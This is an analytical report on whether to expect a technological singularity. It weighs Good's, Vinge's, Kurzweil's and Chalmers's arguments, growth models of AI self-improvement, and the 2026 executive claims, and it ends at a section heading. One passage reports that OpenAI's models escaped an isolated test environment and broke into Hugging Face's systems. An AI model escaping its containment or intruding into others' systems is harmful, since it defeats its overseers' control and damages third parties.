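# Whether to expect a technological singularity, and whether a complete animal brain must be simulated first

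## What is meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical progress becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will bring it about, as machines take over the work of improving machines and human engineers can no longer follow. This report asks whether to expect a singularity, and whether a simulated animal brain would have to come first. The second question arises because some sceptics hold that a singularity cannot be near while nobody can simulate the complete brain of a clever animal such as an African grey parrot or a crow. Their objection has some force, because it seems odd to fear that engineers who cannot reproduce a bird's brain are about to surpass every human being. But the sceptics still need to show either that simulating the bird's brain has to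 come first, or that failure to simulate it is good evidence about the rest of AI.

Human-level AI means a machine that can do the intellectual work humans can do, including research on AI. Companies usually call this "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers also include self-improvement in the definition of superintelligence, as the news site Common Dreams did in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but the two ideas are separable, since a machine could outclass every living mathematician without helping to design its successor.

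On the biological side, a neuron is a nerve cell, which collects signals from other cells and, when enough of them arrive together, sends out an electrical pulse of its own. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that join them. Whole brain emulation goes well beyond a map: it means a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some stated level of detail. (A simulation, in the stricter usage, need only get the outputs right.)

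### Four meanings of the word

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann applied the word to history. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that history seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Von Neumann had in mind a break in human affairs from any technical cause, and Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, a mechanism or a date.

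The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose someone builds a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine can design a better machine than people can, its successor can design a better one still, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. It does not quite follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and if the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows down. The outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning how much progress a given increase in research effort yields as the problems get harder.

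Good also assumed more than he needed to. A machine that surpassed people only at AI research could start the chain, even if it were bad at writing novels or at the things animals do well.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, shifted the emphasis from the machines to the people trying to predict what they will do. In a 1983 magazine piece he likened the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* he described "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). His reasoning came partly from writing fiction. A novelist cannot write a convincing character who is much cleverer than the novelist, and a forecaster has the same problem with a superintelligence. Like Good, Vinge expected the new intelligences to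 create still more intelligent ones, but his limit on prediction does not depend on this, because forecasters would be unable to predict even a single superintelligence that never improved itself.

Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who brought the term to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), places the singularity at a later point on a steady exponential curve, a view he reaffirmed in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He holds that technologies have long improved by a roughly constant factor in each equal period, and that when one technology approaches its limits another takes over. The singularity comes when machine intelligence significantly exceeds all human brainpower combined. Unlike Good, who described machines leaving human intelligence behind, Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, through nanotechnology and devices that connect brains to computers. In remarks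 that appear in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes putting language into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are".

### Where the meanings conflict

Loose versions of these ideas are compatible. One can believe that advances in technology lead to further advances, that machines will become more intelligent than people, and that such machines would be hard to predict. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that the strong versions of Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's theses are incompatible, although people treat them as supporting one another.

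Kurzweil's and Vinge's views conflict most clearly. Kurzweil extends the present curve past the arrival of superhuman intelligence and describes the world that follows, including merged minds. If Vinge is right, nobody can make such a forecast, because the assumptions behind the curve are among the models that people will have to discard.

Kurzweil's view differs from Good's on the shape of the curve of technological progress. Human researchers produced the trends that Kurzweil extends, and human brains stay much the same from one generation of computers to the next. Once machines do the designing, the designers improve with every round, so on Good's account the old trend is a poor guide to what follows. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and a gap of sixteen years is slow for the explosion Good describes.

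The tension between Good and Vinge is milder, since Vinge adopted most of Good's mechanism. But Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A strict reading of Vinge rules out even this conditional forecast of what would follow. The two theses could also diverge in practice, because a chain of self-improvement that stopped only slightly above human ability would be a short version of what Good described, and people might still predict its consequences fairly well.

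The choice of definition also affects whether an animal brain, such as a parrot's or a crow's, must be simulated first. Good's machine may work on any principle, so long as it can design machines, so brains are relevant only if building it requires copying one. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines requires working closely with living brains, but connecting a computer to a brain is a different task from simulating one.

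### The claims of 2026 that it has begun

In 2026, several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had already started. These executives know the technology from the inside, but it is unclear which of the older meanings of "singularity" they have in mind, so their claims are hard to judge against the definitions.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, adding that he expected it to be hugely positive for the world. He recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had mentioned the idea only at lunch and never very seriously. *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026) places the singularity remark about 17 minutes into a 70-minute episode on starting companies.

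The claim fails by Good's definition, and most of the evidence against it comes from Altman himself. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is the current name for Good's loop. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam presents that passage alongside the podcast remark and reports a reply from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met, because Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

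Altman's remark doesn't establish a singularity by Vinge's definition either. That definition requires an intelligence greater than human, and Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) cautions against taking the remark as confirmation that OpenAI had built even human-level AI. Announcing Vinge's singularity while promising that it will turn out well is also odd, because the promise requires a working model of the future, which Vinge's singularity rules out.

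Kurzweil's picture comes closest to Altman's, because Altman expects a gradual transition with no single dramatic breakthrough. But an exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so every stretch of it has the same shape when rescaled. Someone in 1990 could have said "we are in it" with equal justification. Kurzweil avoids this problem by naming a threshold, the point where machines exceed all human brainpower combined, but Altman did not say that machines had reached it. His claim is therefore only that progress is fast and that he expects it to continue.

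Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a lecture on 17 October that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity "has now begun" (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*). He was speaking in Bangkok at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Two days later, introducing the text of the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote slightly more cautiously of "the early stages of the singularity".

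In Bangkok, Clark was describing a wider and looser loop than Good's explosion. Better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the better infrastructure allows for more capable AI. People remain inside this loop, since Clark expects every scientist to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. The loop also depends on power stations and laboratories, which take time to build. In May, Clark had treated an AI system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved as a future event, giving it odds of 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

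Clark relied on a version of Vinge's definition. Kahn reports that he cited Vinge as saying, in effect, that the singularity is the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that humans will struggle to match. This is a much weaker condition than having to throw out every model of the world, and it has arguably been met in mathematics. On a single day in October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, written by one of its unreleased models, on more than 370 open problems. Some mathematicians think that working through the proofs will take months, perhaps years, which would be a fair example of a pace that humans struggle to match. But this is one batch of papers in one subject, where nobody has to wait for an experiment. For science as a whole, Clark predicted only that the pace would pick up in the coming years.

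Some press accounts gave the lecture another meaning. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, explains the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. Clark did not think this had happened. According to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, he judged that the technology remains under human control, with perhaps a few years left to put safeguards in place. He also presented a scenario in which United States output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, against just over $30 trillion now. He admitted that the figure sounded outlandish, and it was conditional on AI continuing to improve. Because the scenario still forecasts economic output, it falls short of Vinge's limit, beyond which such predictions are not possible.

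The other claims have less support. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They cited economic evidence, including that new incorporations through Stripe's service for founding companies had more than doubled and that sign-ups had risen by half in a year. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* notes that the founders conceded the term was vague. They also reported healthy revenue in the same letter, which went out with the news that Stripe was buying another firm. Business affairs as we know them seem able to continue, so even von Neumann's broad sense of the term does not apply. Elon Musk simply asserted on X that "We are in the Singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity stood in the "foothills",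 which implies that the singularity has not yet arrived.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, complained that none of these executives had defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The complaint is fair against Musk but less so against Clark. Most of the people making these claims run or own companies that benefit from the excitement, and Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark spoke. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims against a definition, but it doesn't by itself suggest that the claims are false.

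Two replies to the claims raise harder problems. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days before the podcast. During a security test, with their usual refusals turned down, OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Barrat took this as proof that AI had slipped from human control. The models had escaped the control of the people running the test, but the definition of a singularity concerns control over technical progress. Losing control of a system for several days is a different kind of failure, however alarming, and OpenAI's staff had chosen to run the test and relax the safeguards.

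The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility that nobody could tell whether the singularity had begun. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the point of no return without noticing, and Bostrom thinks that entering the singularity may be similar. If he is right, confident claims that it has or has not begun deserve little weight. The comparison fits Vinge's definition, or any definition based on a point of no return, much better than it fits Good's, because an observer inside the company can find out whether a machine is designing its successors without human help. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in July, because current systems do not keep learning from experience once they are in use.

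So none of the 2026 claims fully meets any of the older definitions. Clark's claim comes closest, mainly in mathematics and under a weaker version of Vinge's definition. How AI is affecting the speed of AI research has to be measured, and calling the result a singularity adds no information.

### Possible, likely, and when

Much of the argument about the singularity conflates three questions. One is whether a singularity is possible, which depends on limits. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to brain theory, argued in 2008 that self-improving machines would run up against bounds on how large and fast computers can be, and would end up where progress was already heading, only somewhat sooner. A reply to Hawkins has to address physics and the returns to research.

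A singularity could be possible but unlikely, for instance because people decide against it. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research, but he also argues that developers should probably slow down now. Any estimate of how likely a singularity is therefore includes a guess about what governments and companies will do.

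The sceptic's point about birds is mainly that a singularity won't come soon, which leaves open whether one could come eventually. The simulated bird brain can be read as either a prerequisite for a singularity or a milestone on the way to one. If it is a prerequisite, the sceptic must show that every route to a self-improving machine requires simulating a brain. If it is a milestone, whether it has been achieved is evidence of how near a singularity is, whether or not a singularity requires it. The milestone reading requires only that progress on simulating brains and progress towards a singularity tend to go together, and the history of the two fields can provide evidence for or against that.

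## The argument that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate

The fullest philosophical version of the case for an intelligence explosion comes from David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spread I. J. Good's reasoning over numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. Slightly reworded, the premises are these:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
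2. If there is human-level AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

It follows that there will be superintelligence, by which Chalmers means a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

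Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so superintelligence in 2200 would fit his argument. A sceptic who says only that the singularity isn't near can accept every premise. But Chalmers also argues that the later steps should go faster than the first, because machines running on hardware much faster than a brain would by then be doing the designing.

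### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers has two main arguments that human-level AI will come. One, examined in a later section, starts from copying the human brain. The other starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The weak point of this argument is that evolution may have succeeded by luck. Nobody would be around to ask the question on a planet where evolution had failed to produce intelligence, so we can infer little from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers grants that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. He claims only that the argument is strong enough that those who disagree should answer it.

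Other critics deny that a machine could match a human mind at all. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem in logic that people can do things no machine can, and Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that an AI needn't be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses unusual physical processes, engineers could build a machine that uses them too. John Searle objected that even a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing. This objection doesn't affect the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, and a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. Another objection is that something non-physical steers the brain and no machine can reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

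The field's record was a better reason for doubt in 2010. Every approach to AI had begun with optimistic predictions and then disappointed, and Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Many specialists now expect it sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate AI research.

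Whether human-level AI leads to something better depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more accurate. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. This counts against the view that superintelligence can only come from simulating brains. An emulated brain might help researchers find a better method, especially if it ran fast, but getting past the human level would still require that other method.

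An opponent can reply that human intelligence may sit at a limit, or on a local peak from which no easy path leads upwards. Chalmers answers that the laws of physics do impose limits, but that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached them. Designers, unlike evolution, can escape a local peak by seeing a promising design some distance away and jumping to it, without passing through a series of small improvements.

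Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one, is supposed to supply the last step. Chalmers points out that the loop depends on the proportionality thesis, his term for the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The argument depends heavily on the thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

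Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that they differed only slightly in design ability, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds this evidence very thin because it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

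Thorstad is right about the example, but Chalmers has a fallback. He can replace intelligence in the argument with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. The thesis then needs to hold only for programs of some suitable kind, and only for as many generations as it takes to get well past the human level. The Turing example doesn't support this version either, since Turing's computers couldn't design anything. The fallback also leaves open what else would improve along with programming. A machine could become a superb programmer while remaining mediocre at chemistry or diplomacy. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are linked to make any explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the link an open question.

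Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to continue. Governments could forbid the research, and a clever machine might decide that building a cleverer successor was against its own interests. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, when he asked them, that the United States would not impose a ban, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers (2012) again claimed that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless specific conditions prevent it.

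### The growth equation

The argument so far gives no way to tell whether the gains from each round of improvement would keep up or shrink. Economists have studied the same problem for other technologies, and the recent work on AI borrows an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = k A^φ L^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research effort and k is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ equals 1, a research team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as the technology advances, because the team has already made the easier discoveries. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how adding researchers affects the rate of progress. If λ equals 1, doubling the number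 of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

With human researchers and φ below 1, steady progress requires an ever larger research workforce. The situation changes once AI does the research. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A, and letting k absorb the fixed quantity of chips, gives

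dA/dt = k A^(φ+λ)

Growth now depends on whether φ + λ is above or below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the doubling before it. If the sum is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Suppose that the first doubling takes twelve months:

| φ + λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold (ten doublings) | Time to improve 1,000,000-fold (twenty doublings) |
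|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

In the top row, the technology keeps improving for ever, but ever more slowly in percentage terms. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the infinitely many doublings, including the first, take a total of 12/(1 − 0.87) months, or about 7.7 years. After twenty doublings, infinitely many remain, and they all occur within the next six months. This is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, because A goes to infinity at a definite date.

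No real technology can do that. In the example, the eleventh doubling takes only three months, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can currently take three months or more. Researchers also have to solve some problems in sequence, chips can run only so fast, and there must be a limit to how efficiently a given chip can do a given task. So the model must become inaccurate at some point before the 7.7 years are up, but we can't use it to work out when.

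In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) models AI self-improvement as a series of steps, with each system taking some time to produce the next. He calls this interval the generation time. If it has a minimum length, only a finite number of steps fit into a finite period, and because each step adds a finite amount, growth never becomes infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the percentage improvement rises with each step. In Ord's example, a system improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after.

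Ord thinks progress will probably begin as a steady exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls, and settle into a much steeper exponential once the generation time can fall no further. Later it will level off as the technology nears some ceiling. Only the middle phase accelerates, but it could still be dramatic enough to count as a technological singularity, which does not require an infinite limit.

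In the equation, A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers without making any of them cleverer, and Ord remarks that the result is really a labour explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems. But they add that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not equal one genius. If so, the equation leaves out the value of greater intelligence and could underestimate what a more capable generation of AI would do.

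### Diminishing returns

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate over a long period. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre fell. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a similar case. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry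 kept up the pace by spending vastly more on it. Thorstad argues that handing the work to machines won't help much, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. (Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called a related obstacle the complexity brake.)

These examples show that φ is below 1 in most fields, and the growth equation already allows for that. Progress fades only if research gets harder faster than better technology adds researchers. Moore's law, which Thorstad takes as a warning, illustrates the difference between these two rates. At one doubling every two years, the transistor count doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so keeping up that pace took about eighteen times the research effort, or just over four doublings. If each doubling of the transistor count had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown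 far more than was needed. However, this comparison overstates the case for an explosion, because research effort here includes spending on equipment, and better software alone does not provide laboratories.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare the recent rate of improvement in AI software with the growth in the number of human researchers that sustained it. Using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, they find that software probably improved faster than the workforce grew. In their model, this means that once AI could carry out the whole research process, progress would speed up even without more chips. Much more advanced systems might then follow within months.

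Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. Their condition for acceleration is that r = λ/(1 − φ), which they call the returns to research effort, is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as φ + λ being above 1. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging over the three areas gives a φ + λ of about 1.39, at which each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

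These figures are much less certain than they look. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends well below 1, to 0.73 in one case and 0.38 in the other, and at those values progress would fade. The averaged λ is 1.40, although most users of the equation assume that λ cannot exceed 1, since a higher value means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. The high λ doesn't matter much, because with λ capped at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years instead of a year and a half.

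The data also come from years when AI companies were rapidly buying more chips. Some gains that the estimates credit to software may have been possible only because the machines were getting bigger, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run, which tends to make r look too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier work with the same growth model and found the evidence on returns inconclusive, but considered runaway growth in software plausible enough that people should prepare for it. The later estimates suggest that r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1 at the present stage of the technology, but they do not support a stronger conclusion.

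Nor can they show that r would stay there. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example, that we can learn nothing about a long process from one observation at one time, also applies here. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, arguing that returns over a limited period cannot reveal whether growth will eventually run away. But the tenfold speed-up requires high returns only for about eight and a half doublings, or a roughly 370-fold improvement in software. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may do little harm to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The main disagreement is whether a 370-fold improvement falls within that range, and neither side has much evidence about it.

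Another of Thorstad's arguments about returns concerns intelligence itself. Over the years, researchers have applied exponentially more computing power to chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, but performance has improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in it would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially. Ord has a good answer for the board games. Players' ratings in chess and Go are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it should also make his opponents cautious, because a curve of AI ability may look exponential only because of the scale chosen.

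### Experiments, chips and waiting time

In the simple growth equation, research consists entirely of thinking. But AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use a great deal of computing power, and twenty million automated researchers could end up waiting for the same machines. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu extend the equation to include experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They show that the outcome depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which they measure by the elasticity of substitution.

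If the elasticity is above 1, additional researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. An explosion then requires φ + λ to be above 1, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers soon become useless without extra experiments, and an explosion happens only if φ alone is above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

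They tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so they could look at how far the companies shifted from staff to machines. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which is easily high enough for an explosion. It was −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, additional thinking achieves nothing without additional experiments.

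The data do not settle which count is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the inputs are guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much of it as it used for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of large-scale experiments never changed, and the pessimistic estimate depends on that number. The optimistic estimate is also flawed, because adding the size of the training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

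Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could get around the bottleneck. They point out that such algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. This works only if small experiments remain informative. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, the same algorithms also make the largest models more efficient, companies use the compute this saves to train something bigger, and the number of full-scale experiments stays the same. AI would then have to become better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind from very small scales. How reliably they can extend them to larger scales is an empirical question, and AI companies hold most of the relevant data.

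Thorstad points out that one slow component can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Any such bottleneck rules out unlimited acceleration, but one of this size would still allow the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues have in mind when they describe a year's progress in five weeks. Most people would call that an explosion. Only a considerably larger bottleneck, such as a third or a half of all research work resisting automation, would keep the speed-up within familiar bounds. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good evidence about which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow progress.

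Training time is another constraint. Eth and Davidson think that more efficient training could shorten each generation, and Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Neither method can reduce training time to zero, which by Ord's argument is enough to prevent a mathematical singularity, but not a rapid rise.

If the shortage of chips does prove decisive, AI might help to make more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. These loops would add computing power as well as thinking, but they are much slower because building factories takes years. An explosion that depended on new factories would give governments and the public far more warning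 than one inside existing data centres.

### S-curves

Many things that grow fast follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. The steep part looks much like an exponential. Thorstad, citing Theodore Modis, warns that people who extend the steep part into the future usually fail to anticipate the levelling off. His best example is the human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to population growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. That year has come, and demographers instead project that the population will peak or level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

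The growth equation for AI could fail in the same way as von Foerster's population curve, which was of the same kind as the bottom row of the table above. For a long time more people had meant more growth, but then that relationship changed for reasons that were not in the formula.

Jeff Hawkins objects that self-improving machines would only reach the limits of computing sooner. This also assumes a ceiling, and he is surely right that there is one. But how disruptive an intelligence explosion would be depends on how high the ceiling is and how quickly machines approach it. Growth can follow an S-curve whether it levels off at two or a thousand times its starting level. Reaching the limits sooner would also matter if people had months to adjust to changes that would otherwise have taken decades.

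Ord lists several possible ceilings, most of them well below the limits of physics. Silicon chips and neural networks could each reach their own limits, even though other designs would have gone further. Training data may lack information that nobody has ever written down. The first self-improving system might also have a flaw that it cannot overcome. The common picture of an explosion that ends in near-perfect intelligence leaves out all of these ceilings. Chalmers's point that humans are unlikely to be near the highest possible intelligence still holds, but a particular technology may never get close to that level.

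An explosion that runs on software alone is limited by the best possible software for existing chips. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the distance to that limit as one of the main inputs to its model, along with the returns to research and the initial speed-up from automation. Estimating this distance is the right way to deal with the objection, since everyone already agrees that the curve will bend somewhere. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody has seen the best possible software. If the distance is short, the explosion would end within a few doublings even if r is well above 1 today.

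### What AI researchers think of the argument

In surveys beginning with the one reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), people who publish machine learning research have rated how likely a version of this argument is to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI.

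Among the 232 people who answered, the median answer was in the 41% to 60% band. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports two later rounds, with 386 and 299 answers, and the median was in the same band both times, even though AI changed a lot over that period. This stability may mean that the argument's plausibility depends little on the state of the technology, or that respondents with no firm view picked the middle.

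The same researchers were much more doubtful about a fast outcome. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after machines could do everything that human workers can. For thirty years after that point, the median was 50% in the first round and 60% in the later ones. On a separate question in the latest round, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth in technology within two years of the same point. Many respondents therefore seem to accept that there is a feedback loop but expect it to take decades to make machines far better than people, which is much closer to Chalmers's timetable than to a sudden explosion.

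Their answers provide some check on the enthusiasm of people who work at AI companies. But knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone an expert on the returns to research across a whole field, and the latest round took place before AI systems did much research of their own.

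## Whether AI research is speeding itself up: measurements from 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI that people could look for the feedback loop in the companies' own records. If the loop is running, AI should be doing a rising share of AI research, that work should be making AI improve faster, and the faster improvement should bring still more acceleration. None of these guarantees the next. AI might take over most of the programming without making research faster, because researchers still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. A tool can also speed up its users once without leading to further acceleration, as a spreadsheet makes accountants faster without helping anyone build a better spreadsheet.

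Ordinary test scores cannot distinguish between these cases. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) may not reflect how much work companies have automated or what follows from it. They propose also tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. But companies hold most of the relevant records, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

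### How much of the research AI does

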